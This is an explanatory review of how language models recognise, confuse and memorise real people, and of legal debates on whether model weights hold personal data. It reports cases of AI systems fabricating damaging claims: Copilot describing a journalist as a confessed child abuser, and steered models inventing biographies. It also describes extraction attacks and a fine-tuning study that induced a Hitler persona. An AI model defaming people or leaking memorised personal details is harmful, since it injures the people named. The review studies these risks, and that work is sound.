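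In the 2-billion-weight chat model, strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing the model's ability to write in that feature's direction made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the two larger models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The unknown-entity feature acts partly through the attention heads that extract attributes. These heads pay less attention to the name when the feature is strong, so it may hinder recall as well as encourage refusal.

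Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a feature that predicts whether an answer will be wrong. The best one could pick out the wrong answer from a random pair of one right and one wrong answer about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemma's internal state therefore contains some information about whether it is about to make a mistake, but this information is far from reliable.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, produced stronger effects in a newer model, Gemma-4-12B, by steering it along a direction for familiarity, again with 42 athletes in each group. Without steering, the model refused to describe 24% of the famous athletes, 81% of the obscure ones and 64% of the invented ones. Strong steering towards "unfamiliar" made it refuse to describe any of the famous athletes. Steering towards "familiar" ended refusals for the other two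 groups, and the model wrote fluent biographies of the invented athletes. Steering of the same strength in random directions mostly produced garbled text. Brzezinka used the same athletes to find the direction and to test it, which may have inflated the effect.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports contrary evidence from the same 2-billion-weight Gemma 2 chat model that Ferrando and colleagues used. A probe separated real entities from fake ones perfectly, but amplifying a feature for unrecognised names by up to 50 times did not change how often the model refused. The direction that best detected fake entities was also almost at right angles to the one that produced refusals.

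The two results may be compatible. Galeone and colleagues amplified a feature in layer 22, which is too late to affect two of the important attribute-extracting heads in Ferrando and colleagues' study, in layers 18 and 20. Galeone and colleagues also asked mostly about invented places and treaties (for example, the capital of "Norlandia"), so their result is weaker evidence about people.

Whether a model acts on the signal seems to depend on how its developers trained it. In Galeone and colleagues' test, Llama 3.2 1B refused to answer for every fake entity, while Gemma 2 2B made up answers roughly 70% of the time. In Brzezinka's comparison of four larger models, a probe could tell real names from invented ones in all four, but only Gemma-4-12B ever refused to answer. It refused 52% to 64% of the time for real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time for cities. This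 pattern looks more like learned caution about biographies than a measure of what the model can recall.

### Two people with one name

A private person can be worse off for sharing a name with a famous one. Suppose a nurse in Hull who has never been in the news is also called Edda Marwick. If the name were unfamiliar, a model like Claude 3.5 Haiku would probably decline to describe her. But the minister has made the name familiar, so the model is more likely to answer, and nearly everything it can recall is about the minister. The mechanism implies this result, but the experiments above did not test people who share a name.

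Magnussen and Böhme, in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, treat confused identity as a separate type of error about people. In one of their examples, the actor Michael Jordan is given the basketball player's birthplace, Brooklyn, instead of his own, Santa Ana. Another merges two US senators named Grundy into one man who served from 1829 to 1838 and again from 1929 to 1930. They found few documented cases of inaccurate personal data of any type, so nobody can say how common such mix-ups are.

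More context should help, but its position may matter. In "the nurse Edda Marwick", attention can carry "nurse" into the vector at "wick", and the MLPs can respond to the occupation and name together. In "Edda Marwick, a nurse in Hull", "nurse" comes after "wick", so it can't affect the vector there. Later tokens can still correct the mistake, but they have to compete with attributes of the minister that the model has already added. Even a highly selective neuron may not solve this, since some of the entity cells that Yona and colleagues found belong to bare names such as David and Paul.

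### The journalist and the crimes

A court reporter's name may appear in hundreds of articles about fraud and abuse. The model recognises the name and has learned real associations between it and these crimes, but it can get the reporter's connection to them wrong.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) examines errors that come from strong associations, such as when a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama did live in Chicago, and texts often mention the two together, but he was not born there. To find such errors among about 12,300 factual queries, the researchers blocked attention from the name to the rest of the sentence and measured how much the model's prediction changed. If a wrong answer changed by more than correct answers did on average, they classed it as driven by an association with the person. In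 Llama 3 8B, this applied to 1,406 of the 8,787 wrong answers.

Errors driven by an association with a name looked much like correct recall inside the model. Methods for detecting hallucinations from a model's activity or confidence scored 0.48 to 0.69 on these errors and 0.86 to 0.93 on errors that did not depend on the name, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training the model to refuse worked for only 33% of the association-driven errors, compared with 82% of the others. Association-driven errors made up 1% of answers about the least popular subjects and 14% of answers about the most popular. Some of the similarity to correct recall arises because the researchers selected errors that relied heavily on the name, but these errors also resembled correct recall in tests that were not used to select them.

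In August 2024, Microsoft's Bing Copilot described the German journalist Martin Bernklau as a man who had confessed in court to child abuse. Bernklau had reported on such cases, and Magnussen and Böhme know of no accusation against him. They call this a role error, because the event is real but the person's part in it is wrong. The case also fits Cheang and colleagues' description, although they did not test journalists. Another model made the same kind of error about Brian Hood, the whistleblower in a bribery scandal at Australia's Reserve Bank, when it described him as one of the people convicted. Errors like these have led to legal complaints, and Copilot eventually blocked Bernklau's name.

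The Bernklau case doesn't show where the association came from. The model may have learned it in training, or Copilot may have searched the web and misread articles with his byline. Either way, a familiarity check would not have helped much. It can prevent an answer about someone unfamiliar to the model, but Bernklau's name did appear alongside the crimes.

### From the facts back to the name

In all these cases, the model starts from a name and looks for facts. It often does much worse when it starts from facts and looks for a name. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Cruise when asked for Pfeiffer's son. They asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. When they took the parents it had named and asked for their famous child, it succeeded 33%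 of the time, even with ten attempts per question.

Some of this might be because GPT-4's privacy training taught it not to identify a little-known parent's child, but Llama 1 models without such training showed the same pattern. The researchers also ran a more controlled test with invented people. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The model could then describe the people from their names 50% of the time, but it never named them from their descriptions, and it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. However, models could easily reverse such a sentence when it was in the prompt.

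The likely reason is that training rewards a model for predicting the next token. The sentence "Edda Marwick was born in Leeds" trains the model to predict "Leeds" from "Marwick", but not "Marwick" from "Leeds". Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that models learn the reverse only when training explicitly makes them predict the name. Even then, the models seem to store the two directions as separate entries. A model may therefore have to learn Marwick's birthplace separately in each direction, and may have learned it in only one.

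Some facts about a person can't be reversed. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a sentence doesn't always give a valid question. For example, "Marwick trained as a vet" doesn't make Marwick the answer to "Who trained as a vet?", because many other people did too.

Changes to the training data help to some extent. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) tested this on 100,000 invented biographies by also training the model on reversed text. Some ways of reversing the text let the model name a person from biographical details, but accuracy stayed near zero when it had only a date of birth. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training data in a different way and raised a one-billion-weight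 model's accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to 50%.

Larger models still have the problem, though less severely. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the text that preceded it on Wikipedia. By this generous standard, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. It counted a fact as known only if the model could answer four questions about it, two in each direction. Without reasoning first, the leading models failed this test for 25% to 33% of the facts.

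Reversed questions were harder than direct ones, but the difference disappeared when the models could choose from four answers. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but fail to retrieve it. But the models could also have answered the multiple-choice questions by recalling facts about each name and picking the one that fit, which only requires links from names to facts.

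Reasoning may help for the same reason. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had stored but couldn't recall directly, with some of the largest gains on reversed questions. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) describes a model that recalls the description for a candidate name and stops if it matches the question. Reasoning improved the model's results, but strict reversals from memory remained difficult. This search also depends on producing the right name to check. A model asked which actor's mother is called Pfeiffer can run through famous actors, but a model asked a similar question about a town councillor is unlikely to come up with the right name.

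### A persona from harmless details

Biographical details can sometimes lead a model to a person even when the training text didn't put them before the name, although the reversal curse might suggest otherwise. In *Weird Generalization* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmless biographical details that matched Adolf Hitler's life. The model adopted Hitler's persona, even though none of the details would identify him on its own.

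The reversal experiments gave the model fewer clues. If each detail fitted one famous person in ten, and the details were independent, six together would fit only one in a million. Details of a real life aren't independent, but a long list can still single someone out. Another difference is that Berglund and colleagues asked for a name, whereas Betley and colleagues trained the model to give a whole set of answers. A plausible explanation is that the model already had a pattern for how Hitler would answer, which made all those answers likely, and that training strengthened it. If so, the model can link a set of attributes to a person even if it fails to name that person when asked.

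Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, 2026) studied how a persona learned in one area spreads to others. They found that models that showed the persona more strongly in the area they were trained on also showed it more strongly elsewhere, and that Qwen and Llama models followed roughly the same curve. Training for less time or at a lower learning rate reduced the spread mainly by weakening the persona everywhere. For unsafe behaviour, fine-tuning only the later layers reduced the spread while the model still learned the behaviour strongly in the original area. These results concern personas in general, so they don't show how easily a model will adopt a particular real person's persona.

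Hitler is also an extreme case, because few people have been written about more. A model's training data probably contains these details many times, in many combinations and both before and after his name. If someone fine-tuned a model on harmless details about Edda Marwick the town councillor, the model would have far less to connect them to, and might only learn to sound like a local politician from Yorkshire.

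## What models say about people who are not famous

Suppose a user asks a chat model about Edda Marwick, the nurse in Hull who has never been in the news. If the model answers, it may say that she is a British woman who speaks English and has brown hair, all of which may be true. The reply alone doesn't show whether the model memorised these details or inferred them from her name. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model may also have given the answer it would give about anyone.

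Comparing names gives better evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "Hull" a probability of 20% as the next word after "Edda Marwick lives in". If "Hull" also gets 20% after "This person lives in", the name makes no difference and the model is giving a default answer. If "Hull" gets 1% after "This person lives in" but 20% after a similar name, such as "Edda Marwell", the model is probably guessing from the type of name. If "Hull" gets 20% only after the exact name, the model has probably learned something about an Edda Marwick, though not necessarily the one in question.

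### WikiMem: comparing a name with its lookalikes

*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) introduces WikiMem, a dataset and scoring method that uses this kind of comparison. WikiMem splits a fact into a person, a property and a value, such as Edda Marwick, residence and Hull, and turns it into short test sentences called canaries, such as "Edda Marwick lives in Hull". Each property has several paraphrases because small changes in wording can change a model's answer. The dataset covers 243 properties from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and supplies 100 false alternatives for each, such as "Edda Marwick lives in Porto".

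For every sentence, the researcher computes the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is lower the more probable the model finds the sentence. The score for a value then compares the real name with "This person" and with lookalike names, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe":

score = [NLL with "This person" − NLL with the real name] − average of [NLL with "This person" − NLL with a lookalike name]

The two "This person" terms cancel, which leaves a simpler formula:

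score = average NLL with lookalike names − NLL with the real name

WikiMem therefore measures how much better a value fits a person's name than it fits similar names. For a given wording, it counts a fact as memorised if the true value scores higher than all the false ones.

Staufer used WikiMem to test 15 models on 200 people. Llama 3.1 8B ranked the true value first in 38.8% of tests for well-known people and 22.4% for lesser-known people. But even the lesser-known people had Wikidata entries, so the results are of little use for judging what models say about people without one. WikiMem also requires the probabilities a model assigns to sentences the researcher has written, and commercial chat services usually don't provide those probabilities.

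### LMP2: a version for commercial chatbots

In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) adapted WikiMem for these services. Their browser tool, the Language Model Privacy Probe (LMP2), lets people check what a model associates with their own name.

Marwick would enter her name and the true answer, "Hull". The browser sends only the first two letters, "Hu", and the server adds 20 random two-letter fragments, such as "Po" and "Wu", to stand in for false alternatives. It puts each of the 21 fragments at the end of five differently worded sentences, such as "Edda Marwick lives in Hu", which makes 105 prompts. The model must reply with only the corrected last word or words. It might turn "Hu" into "Hull" or "Hungary", or reply "Hull" even when the fragment is "Po".

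LMP2 also uses the model's replies to the same prompts with "Person" in place of the name. It subtracts the probability of each answer for "Person" from its probability for Marwick, and then scores the answers:

score = 0.95 × (number of times the answer came up ÷ number for the most frequent answer) + 0.05 × average probability after subtraction

The table shows how this might turn out for Marwick. All the numbers are invented.

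| Answer | Times it came up | Average probability after subtraction | Score | Association strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hull | 40 | 0.5 | 0.975 | 53% |
| London | 20 | 0.3 | 0.490 | 27% |
| Hungary | 10 | 0.1 | 0.243 | 13% |
| Yorkshire | 5 | 0.1 | 0.124 | 7% |

The other 30 replies are spread over 16 different answers. When there is one true answer, LMP2 keeps about the top fifth of the 20 best candidates, which here means four. The association strengths are the scores of those four, rescaled to add up to 100%.

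A separate confidence measure shows how strongly the evidence points to a single answer. LMP2 multiplies each answer's count by its average probability, which gives 20 for Hull, 6 for London, 1 for Hungary and 0.5 for Yorkshire. If the 16 other answers share another 2.5 equally, Hull has 20 out of 30, or 67%. LMP2 also calculates how lopsided the whole distribution is, here 89% of the maximum, and reports the higher of the two figures as its confidence.

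High confidence does not show that the model remembers Marwick. LMP2 drops the lookalike names, so anything the model can guess from her name counts as an association with her. Subtracting the probability for "Person" also barely changes which answer ranks first, because it affects only the part of the score weighted at 5%.

A comparison of the two methods on Llama 3.1 8B and the same 100 well-known people fits this concern. Success rates were higher with LMP2 than with WikiMem for sex or gender (54% against 6%), citizenship (53% against 37%) and languages (54% against 39%), which a name often suggests. They were lower for place of birth (42% against 77%) and occupation (65% against 78%), which are harder to guess from a name. The methods differ in other ways too, and Staufer and Morehouse attribute the two lower rates to LMP2's greater sensitivity to wording. But LMP2 still seems to pick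 up more guessing from names than WikiMem does.

### Famous names and non-existent ones

Staufer and Morehouse tested eight models on 50 attributes of 100 famous people. They also tested the models on 100 names that, as far as they could tell, belong to nobody. They made these names by combining first names and surnames from different countries, and discarded any combination for which Google suggested a similar name.

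Confidence was generally higher for famous names, though the gap was small for Gemini Flash 2.0 and Llama 3.1 8B. Grok-3 and GPT-5 were the most accurate on famous people, with F1 scores of 0.54 and 0.47, where 1 means a model gave every true value and no false ones. Ministral 8B and Qwen3 4B scored below 0.2. Several models also repeated the same wrong answer with high confidence, such as "ambidextrous" for handedness. Unlike the other models, Ministral had almost no confidence in any answer about non-existent names.

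The gap between famous and non-existent names shows that the models treat them differently, but it doesn't measure memory alone. A Polish first name with a Portuguese surname gives a model mixed signals, while most real names give clearer ones. Some of the gap may come from real names being easier to guess about.

Dates of birth should be better evidence of memory, because the chance of guessing a full date correctly is less than 1 in 35,000. Staufer and Morehouse report that 83% of GPT-4o's selected answers for famous people's birth dates were correct. However, their matching rule accepts answers that only resemble the truth, and they also report zero recall (the share of true values found) for birth dates in all eight models. These two figures are hard to reconcile, so the 83% is weak evidence, though large models surely do remember many famous people's birthdays.

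### What GPT-4o got right about ordinary people

The user studies involved 458 EU residents. Of these, 155 answered a survey, and 303 from 19 countries tried LMP2 with GPT-4o. Each person who used the tool chose three attributes and judged the answers. The top answer was correct 45% of the time, and 11 of the 50 attributes reached at least 60%:

| Attribute | Correct | People who chose it |
|---|---|---|
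| Sex or gender | 94% | 105 |
| Number of people killed | 88% | 8 |
| Sexual orientation | 84% | 61 |
| Native language | 77% | 56 |
| Eye colour | 72% | 54 |
| Hair colour | 72% | 43 |
| Facial hair | 71% | 14 |
| Awards received | 67% | 3 |
| Languages spoken | 63% | 30 |
| Country of citizenship | 62% | 28 |
| Place of education | 60% | 10 |

Base rates alone could explain some of these results. The number of people killed is presumably zero for almost every participant. Staufer and Morehouse do not report how many participants were heterosexual, but most adults are, so answering "heterosexual" every time would probably do about as well as GPT-4o did. The 67% figure for awards means two people out of three.

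Always answering "male" would have been right for about 62% of the participants, compared with GPT-4o's 94%. Giving everyone the same native language would have done much worse than GPT-4o's 77%, because the largest group, those living in Portugal, made up only 19% of the sample. But many first names indicate sex and many surnames indicate a language, so neither result requires any memory of the person.

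GPT-4o's accuracy on eye and hair colour is harder to explain. Staufer and Morehouse found that it stayed fairly high for less common colours, whereas a model that always answered "brown" would be wrong about everyone with blue eyes. They take this as evidence against simple guessing, but call the analysis exploratory because some groups were tiny. A name can help the model guess here too, since blue eyes are more common in some countries than in others.

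LMP2 may also have revealed the answer to the model. Its random fragments always contain a vowel, so they never include "bl" or "br". In a test of eye colour, GPT-4o therefore received "bl" only if the participant had entered a colour such as "blue". Only a few of the prompts were hints like this, but they may have a large effect. In a check on famous people with Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate was 53.0% with only the true letters and 53.5% with 20 random fragments added. Testing the same people without the true letters would show how much the hints help, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

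Staufer and Morehouse also looked for signs of memory. Answers were correct 61% of the time for details that participants had seen or put online, and 32% of the time for other details. They conclude that inference isn't the whole story. But details that are easy to guess, such as sex and native language, are also often online, so a fairer test would use details that are online but hard to guess:

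- Of the 30 people who chose occupation, 25 said it was online, and GPT-4o got two right.
- Of the 23 who chose academic degree, 20 said it was online, and GPT-4o got four right.
- Of the 54 who chose eye colour, only 18 said it was online, and GPT-4o got 39 right.

Accuracy thus seems to depend more on how easy a detail is to guess than on whether it is online. LMP2 handles multi-word answers poorly, which may have lowered the score for occupations. But with much the same method, 61% of GPT-4o's answers about famous people's occupations were correct, so LMP2 can find an occupation when the model has learned it.

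The results for different kinds of name are further evidence that GPT-4o guessed most of its correct answers, though it may have remembered a few participants. Accuracy was 50% for people who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28% for those who thought it did not. It was also slightly lower for rare names (46%) than for common ones (50%), whereas a model that remembered these people should have been more accurate for rare names, because fewer people share them.

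LMP2 also can't measure how often a chatbot would volunteer such guesses. It prompts the model for a single word or phrase, which discourages the model from declining, and Staufer and Morehouse think the interface they used has fewer safety filters than the public chatbot. Staufer and colleagues also note that the prompts are only in English. They add that jobs and addresses change, so a wrong answer can be out of date rather than invented. Adding "from Hull" to distinguish Marwick from other people with her name could also lead the model to answer with stereotypes about people from Hull.

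### Email addresses and phone numbers

Contact details are a better test of memory than eye colour because they are harder to guess. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in 32 languages. The researchers chose models trained on a public collection of web text, which let them check what was in the training data.

The researchers gave each model the text that came just before an email address or phone number in the training data. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. They then measured how much of each answer the prompt already contained:

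overlap = length of the longest string shared by the prompt and the answer ÷ length of the answer

Luo and colleagues measured how much email addresses and phone numbers overlapped with the text of the prompt. The average overlap was 0.90 for the email addresses that the model got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. Someone's name often makes up most of their email address, so a model can build the address from the name. In many of the successful phone-number cases, the prompt already contained a nearly identical number, such as a fax line. When the researchers counted only cases with low overlap, the success rate fell to nearly zero in every language. When the prompt gave little more than a name, the largest model produced about 0.06% of the email addresses and less than 0.01% of the phone numbers.

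This is good evidence that earlier studies overstated how much these models memorise about people, but the result may not hold for the much larger models in use today. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that memorisation increases with model size, and that many studies let the model answer only once, which may not reflect how people use these systems.

A low average can also hide serious individual cases. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) uses a measure called k-eidetic memorisation, which covers strings that someone can extract from the model and that appear in at most k training documents. A low k is more worrying because a phone number in only two documents is much closer to private than a phrase in thousands. If Marwick's number appeared once in a staff list, a model that reproduced it could spread it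 far beyond the list's original readers.

A model can also infer things about people who don't appear in its training data, if it can read something they wrote. According to Staufer, Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that large models could predict traits such as location, gender and income from Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy. This ability doesn't depend on the person's name, so neither WikiMem nor LMP2 measures it.

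### What participants objected to

Few participants objected to what LMP2 showed them. They considered 4% of the outputs a privacy violation and were unsure about another 9%. Even when an output was correct, they considered it a violation only 5% of the time. The most common reaction was "neutral". Sexual orientation caused more concern, with six of the 61 people who tested it reporting a violation.

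These low figures partly reflect what people chose to test. Survey participants worried most about a model producing their phone number, home address or medical conditions. But fewer than 3% of those who used LMP2 tested their phone number, and fewer than 3% tested a medical condition. The results are therefore mostly reactions to details such as sex and eye colour. The participants were also mostly young and male.

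Few people saw a violation, but 72% wanted to have any personal data that models generate about them erased or corrected. Some felt that the data belonged to them, while others feared misuse or errors. Someone can see no violation in a guess about their hair and still want a way to remove their address. The question may also have encouraged agreement, because it first explained that European law gives people a right to have personal data erased or corrected. Whether that right applies to a model's weights depends on whether they contain personal data.

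### A correct guess and a remembered fact

Suppose a model correctly tells a user that Marwick's native language is English. If it guessed from her name, the user has learned little that the name didn't already suggest. A phone number memorised from an old staff list reveals more, because nobody could work it out from her name and a stranger could use it to contact her. On this view, a correct guess wrongs her less than a memorised detail like the phone number, because it reveals less about her.

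The main objection is that the user can't tell whether the model is recalling something or guessing. Staufer and colleagues argue that the harm often comes from attaching a claim to a named person, accurate or not. If a model writes that a man is gay and happens to be right, people may treat him differently even though the model had no evidence. This could harm him as much as if the model had remembered a private message.

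The strength of this objection depends on the attribute. A correct guess about someone's native language rarely does any harm, while one about sexual orientation or health can do a lot. Another objection applies only to guesses. Even a person the model got right can object to being treated as typical of people with similar names, because the model would have made the same claim about the others, including those for whom it is false.

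Clearer wording would answer much of this complaint. A model could write that a surname is common in Portugal instead of stating that a particular person is Portuguese. The user would get the same evidence without mistaking it for knowledge about that person. But rewording would not make it harmless to reveal a phone number the model had memorised.

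## Whether a model contains personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to see, correct and erase personal data that organisations hold about them. This right clearly covers a staff list with Edda Marwick's phone number on it. A model's weights are a harder case, because they are billions of numbers and none of them is her phone number. The argument that weights can contain personal data runs as follows:

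1. Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person.
2. For some people, prompting a model with a name reliably yields such information.
3. If people can reliably draw information out of something, that thing contains it.
4. So the weights of such a model contain personal data.

Data protection authorities disagree about whether a model contains personal data. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024) concluded that language models store no personal data, although chatbots that use them may still process it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024) that the answer depends on the model.

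### Whether the numbers relate to anyone

The Hamburg authority starts with the example of the name "Mia Müller", which is split into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training teaches the model that "ller" often follows "Mü", but none of this is information about a woman called Mia Müller. The EU's Court of Justice has dealt with IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. In the authority's reading, such things are personal data because they point to a particular person or to something that belongs to them, while tokens and the statistical links between them do not.

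That is true of tokens, but a model's information about people is in the weights that combine them, and some of these weights are quite specific to one person, as the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B suggest. Similarly, an exam script relates to the candidate even though no single letter in it does. The EDPB accepts that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. Another German regulator, Baden-Württemberg's, also departed from Hamburg's reasoning. It said in October 2024 that numbers which encode data may be enough to identify someone, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*.

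Jansen and Meyerdierks (2026), in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, argue that a hallucinated statement about an identifiable person can be personal data, depending on whether it appears factual or fictional. If a user asks for a crime story with Marwick as the villain, few readers will take the result as information about her, but more are likely to take a plain answer to "Who is Edda Marwick?" that way. A false statement can still be personal data, because the GDPR requires organisations to correct or erase inaccurate personal data, which would make no sense if only true statements counted.

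### How reliably the information comes out

A name reliably brings out facts about many famous people. The LMP2 study gave little evidence of this for everyone else.

This narrows the conclusion but doesn't refute it. If a model has memorised Barack Obama's birth date, its weights contain personal data, but that doesn't mean they contain anything about the nurse in Hull. She could have every right to ask what the weights hold about her, and the correct answer could still be that they hold nothing.

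The Hamburg Commissioner objects that models usually reproduce training data only under targeted attacks. Under the Court of Justice's case law, a way of identifying someone counts only if it is lawful and doesn't take disproportionate effort. Attacks require expertise, and checking the results requires access to the training data, which developers rarely publish in full. Researchers had estimated that one attack cost $200, but the Commissioner replies that this covers only the 25 million queries, not the experts' time or the comparison with nine terabytes of text. The Commissioner adds that deliberately bypassing a developer's safeguards may be illegal in Germany.

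These points are somewhat persuasive for a private phone number but hardly persuasive for Obama's birth date, which any user can get with one ordinary question and check in an encyclopedia. The authority has a stronger argument when it notes that a plausible answer may match the training data by coincidence, though coincidence is an unlikely explanation when a model repeatedly gives the correct full date of birth.

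### Whether it was in the weights

The Hamburg authority also argues that a model never retrieves anything but generates each answer from probabilities, and that no key can restore the training data as one can restore an encrypted text. But something can contain information without containing all of its source. A heavily compressed photograph of Marwick is still a photograph of her, even though much of the original detail is permanently lost. It doesn't matter much that the model has to calculate its answer, since a computer also has to calculate to open a compressed file.

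A better objection concerns the role of the prompt. VISCHER (2024), a Swiss law firm, describes the prompt as the key to identification and asks, for each application, whether anyone is reasonably likely to enter a prompt that identifies someone. On this view, the same weights could count as personal data in a public chatbot but not in a tool that only sorts invoices. This fits the law's focus on likely means of identification, but it makes the weights' legal status depend on how their owner plans to use them, which can change quickly.

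A prompt or a web page that a chatbot has retrieved can also give away the answer, as prompts did in many of the successful phone-number extractions that Luo and colleagues studied. Inferring that a model contains the information it outputs is therefore sound only if that information comes neither from the model's input nor from patterns that fit anyone with a similar name. With that restriction, this inference is hard to reject.

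Courts have faced a similar question in copyright law, and two answered it differently within a week in November 2025. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because its weights did not store them. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case about German song lyrics, the Munich Regional Court held that the weights did contain copies, because simple prompts reproduced the lyrics. Both are first-instance rulings. Getty obtained permission to appeal, and the Munich judgment was not final when issued.

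Neither ruling decides whether a model contains personal data. Copyright protects the form of a work, so a court has to look for a copy of it, but data protection law covers information in any form. A model that reproduces no sentence ever written about Marwick may still hold her date of birth. The London ruling is therefore weak support for the Hamburg view. The Munich ruling supports the opposing view somewhat more strongly, because if weights can hold a song lyric, they can presumably hold a date too.

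### The European test

Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a finished model always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB answered that it does not always do so, because information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the model's parameters.

Some models can never count as anonymous. The EDPB gives two examples, a model that imitates a particular person's voice and any model designed to answer questions about specific people using personal data from its training. A general chatbot arguably fits the second description, since its developers want it to answer questions about politicians and athletes.

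Any other model is anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data from it is insignificant for every person in the training data. This applies both to extracting data directly from the model and to obtaining it through queries, deliberately or by accident. Authorities have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, which depend on cost, time, available technology and who has access. A model that anyone can download therefore faces a stricter test than one that only a company's employees can use.

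The developer has to supply the evidence. Passing a test against known attacks only shows that the model resists those attacks. If an authority can't confirm from the documentation that the developer's measures worked, it may find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. It is therefore difficult to show that a large public chatbot is anonymous, though it may not be for a small model with carefully filtered training data. The EDPB gives no figure for "insignificant", so two authorities could test the same model and disagree. Authorities must take the utmost account of the Opinion, but it does not bind the courts.

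### California's answer

California instead amended its statute, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), through Assembly Bill 1008. *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, by Francis, Do and Gray, reports that the governor signed the bill on 28 September 2024. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (2024), personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including compressed and encrypted files, metadata and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

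An earlier draft named "the model weights of artificial neural networks" instead. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) records the dispute over that wording. Industry groups argued that weights are mathematical values containing no personal data, and that nobody could handle access or deletion requests for them. The bill's author compared text models to zip files and warned that a business could compress people's data into a model and sell it. The author then agreed to the wording about systems. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, still joined a veto request arguing that an AI system isn't a format for storing information at all.

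The new wording changes what the law covers. A chatbot that looks Marwick up on the web can output personal information even if its weights hold nothing about her. But a developer could argue that a filter makes its system incapable of outputting her address, although the weights still hold it. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a think tank, warned before the bill became law that neither the bill nor the CCPA defines "artificial intelligence systems", so the clause's scope is unclear.

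California's definition of personal information is also narrower than the European one. It excludes lawfully obtained, truthful information of public concern, and publicly available information, such as facts that a business reasonably believes came from widely distributed media. If Marwick the minister lived in California, most of what a model had learned about her from newspapers would probably fall outside the law. The law would probably still cover a conviction that the model invented, because it is neither truthful nor taken from the media. The right to deletion is even narrower. It covers only information that the business collected from the person, so a phone number that a developer scraped from somebody else's website may not qualify.

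### A zip file, a rare answer and a lucky guess

Three cases help to separate these positions. In each, the question is whether a file contains Marwick's date of birth.

A compressed copy of a staff list can contain personal data even though nobody can read an employee's date of birth in the raw bytes, because ordinary software restores it every time. California's privacy statute explicitly lists compressed files, and the EDPB's remarks about encoded information cover them too. The Hamburg data protection authority would presumably agree, since it accepts that encrypted text keeps all its information. The dispute about AI models must therefore be about something other than whether people can read the numbers in them.

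Next, suppose a model gives the right date once in a thousand tries, which is at least 35 times better than random guessing. Whether anyone can use this depends on the model's other answers. If they are spread evenly over 35,000 dates, a user who asks 10,000 times will see the right date about ten times and any particular wrong one about 0.3 times, so the right date will usually stand out. At the price per query in the attack that the Hamburg authority discusses, those 10,000 queries would cost about eight cents.

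But suppose the model also gives 40 wrong dates 20 times each in every thousand tries. A user who sees only the answers has no reason to pick the right one. Someone with the weights might still find it by comparing Marwick's name with similar names, as WikiMem does, because the model may give the same 40 wrong dates for those names too. The EDPB requires authorities to consider direct access to the model, so publishing the weights could change whether the model legally counts as containing personal data. California's wording seems to cover the model whether or not the weights are published, because the model can output the date. Under the Hamburg view, the weights contain no personal data, however often the model gives the right date.

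In the last case, the model outputs "1 January 1970" for every name it doesn't recognise, and Marwick happens to have been born that day. The answer is correct, but the weights would be the same if she had been born in 1980, so they contain a default answer and no information about her. The reply the user sees is still a factual claim about a named woman, so it can be personal data even though the weights contain none. California's law is less clear, because its phrase "capable of outputting" doesn't distinguish memorised information from a guess that happens to be correct.

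### Access, correction and erasure

Even the Hamburg Commissioner accepts that people have rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs. If a company's chatbot gives false information about someone, that person can ask the company for access, correction and, where applicable, erasure. The disagreement is about how much the company must do in response.

| Right | If the weights contain data about her | If only inputs and outputs do |
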